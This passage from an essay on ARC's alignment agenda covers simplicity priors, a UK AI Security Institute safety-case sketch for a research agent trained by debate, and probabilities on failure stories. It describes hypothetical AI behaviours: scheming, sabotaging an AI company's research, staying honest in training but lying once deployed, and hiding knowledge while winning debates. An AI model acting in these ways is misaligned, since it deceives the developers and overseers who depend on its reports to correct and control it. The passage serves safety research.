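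A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* had a broader doubt. A simplicity prior might explain what deep learning memorises and what it derives, but it does not necessarily eliminate scheming. ARC's explanations would have to cover a model's scheming even if that made nothing simpler and had no effect on the model's performance, without spending effort on countless irrelevant details. The 2026 answer is that one explanation, roughly as large as the model, should cover all of its structure, so nobody has to choose in advance which details to explain.

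AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, has a very short description: the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. But recovering the network from this description would require repeating all of its training. ARC's overview suggests adding a series of longer programs that each take less time to run, which would bring back running time as a measure alongside length.

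### Arguments with numbered premises

A developer could also argue directly that a system is safe and list every premise. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published a sketch of such an argument, called a safety case, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer trains the agent through debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers and a judge decides who is right, and continues training after deployment. The argument has four main premises:

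1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest once deployed.
4. The deployment can tolerate some errors.

The third premise is an assumption about generalisation. The agent might be honest throughout training and start lying when it recognises that the work is real. The continued training is meant to prevent this. A critic can challenge the premise without inventing a detailed story about how the agent would cheat. The developer then has to support the premise itself, because showing that one story is far-fetched would not answer the challenge.

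The second premise is open to the ELK report's objection that gradient descent may learn things people and their AI assistants cannot. If so, even if debate worked as well as anyone could hope, an agent could win every debate and still hide something that no opponent could bring up.

The fourth premise limits where the argument applies. If the agent produces 10,000 results and is dishonest about 0.1% of them, the company has ten bad results. It may survive them if no small group of results can do lasting harm, but in the SmartVault example a single bad result is enough to lose the diamond.

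Listing the four premises also shows how much evidence the developer needs. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. To be sure that chance is below 1% without knowing how the premises are related, the developer would have to get the average chance per premise below 0.25%. In *My research methodology*, Christiano hopes at best for convincing arguments and some years of trying and failing to find a plausible failure story, and does not expect a literal proof of safety. He would therefore want a breaker to keep looking even after someone had written a safety case.

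### Putting probabilities on failure stories

A counterexample can defeat a proposal whether its chance of coming true is 30% or one in a million. This makes sense for a builder who wants a guarantee, but someone with a limited budget needs probabilities to decide which failure to guard against first. Probabilities would also expose disagreements that the word "plausible" hides, since two researchers who both call the human simulator plausible might put its chances at 40% and 1%.

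Christiano often tests a story by adding detail, which makes its probability hard to interpret because every detail makes the story less likely. If a story starts at 20% and gains five details, each with an even chance of being right given the ones before it, its probability falls to about 0.6%, but a failure of the same general kind is as likely as before. Adding up the probabilities of all the detailed versions would solve this only if someone could list them all without counting any twice.

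These numerical estimates also deserve little trust, since experts misjudged the effects of narrow fine-tuning. A developer who relied on a low estimate could stop looking for a failure that is actually quite likely.

Christiano does give probabilities, but for broader claims than a single story. In the 2021 report, he gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible. In *Returning to ARC*, he guesses a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He uses this figure to argue for working on a backup plan, and estimates that ARC's work could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%. If the backup plan helps only when existing methods break down, someone who put the chance of a breakdown at 2–3% would expect about a tenth of that benefit. The guess therefore strongly affects what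 people should work on, although nobody can check it yet.

A breaker can avoid the problem with detail by stipulating the test case as before and giving a probability only for the selection claim. For the rewritten counterexample, the breaker would forecast how close training comes to the shortest reporter. The forecast might be a 60% chance that it comes within 1 million bits and a 90% chance that it comes within 10 million. Adding detail about the robber or the cameras would not change these probabilities. Researchers could check similar forecasts on smaller tasks whose shortest solutions they know.
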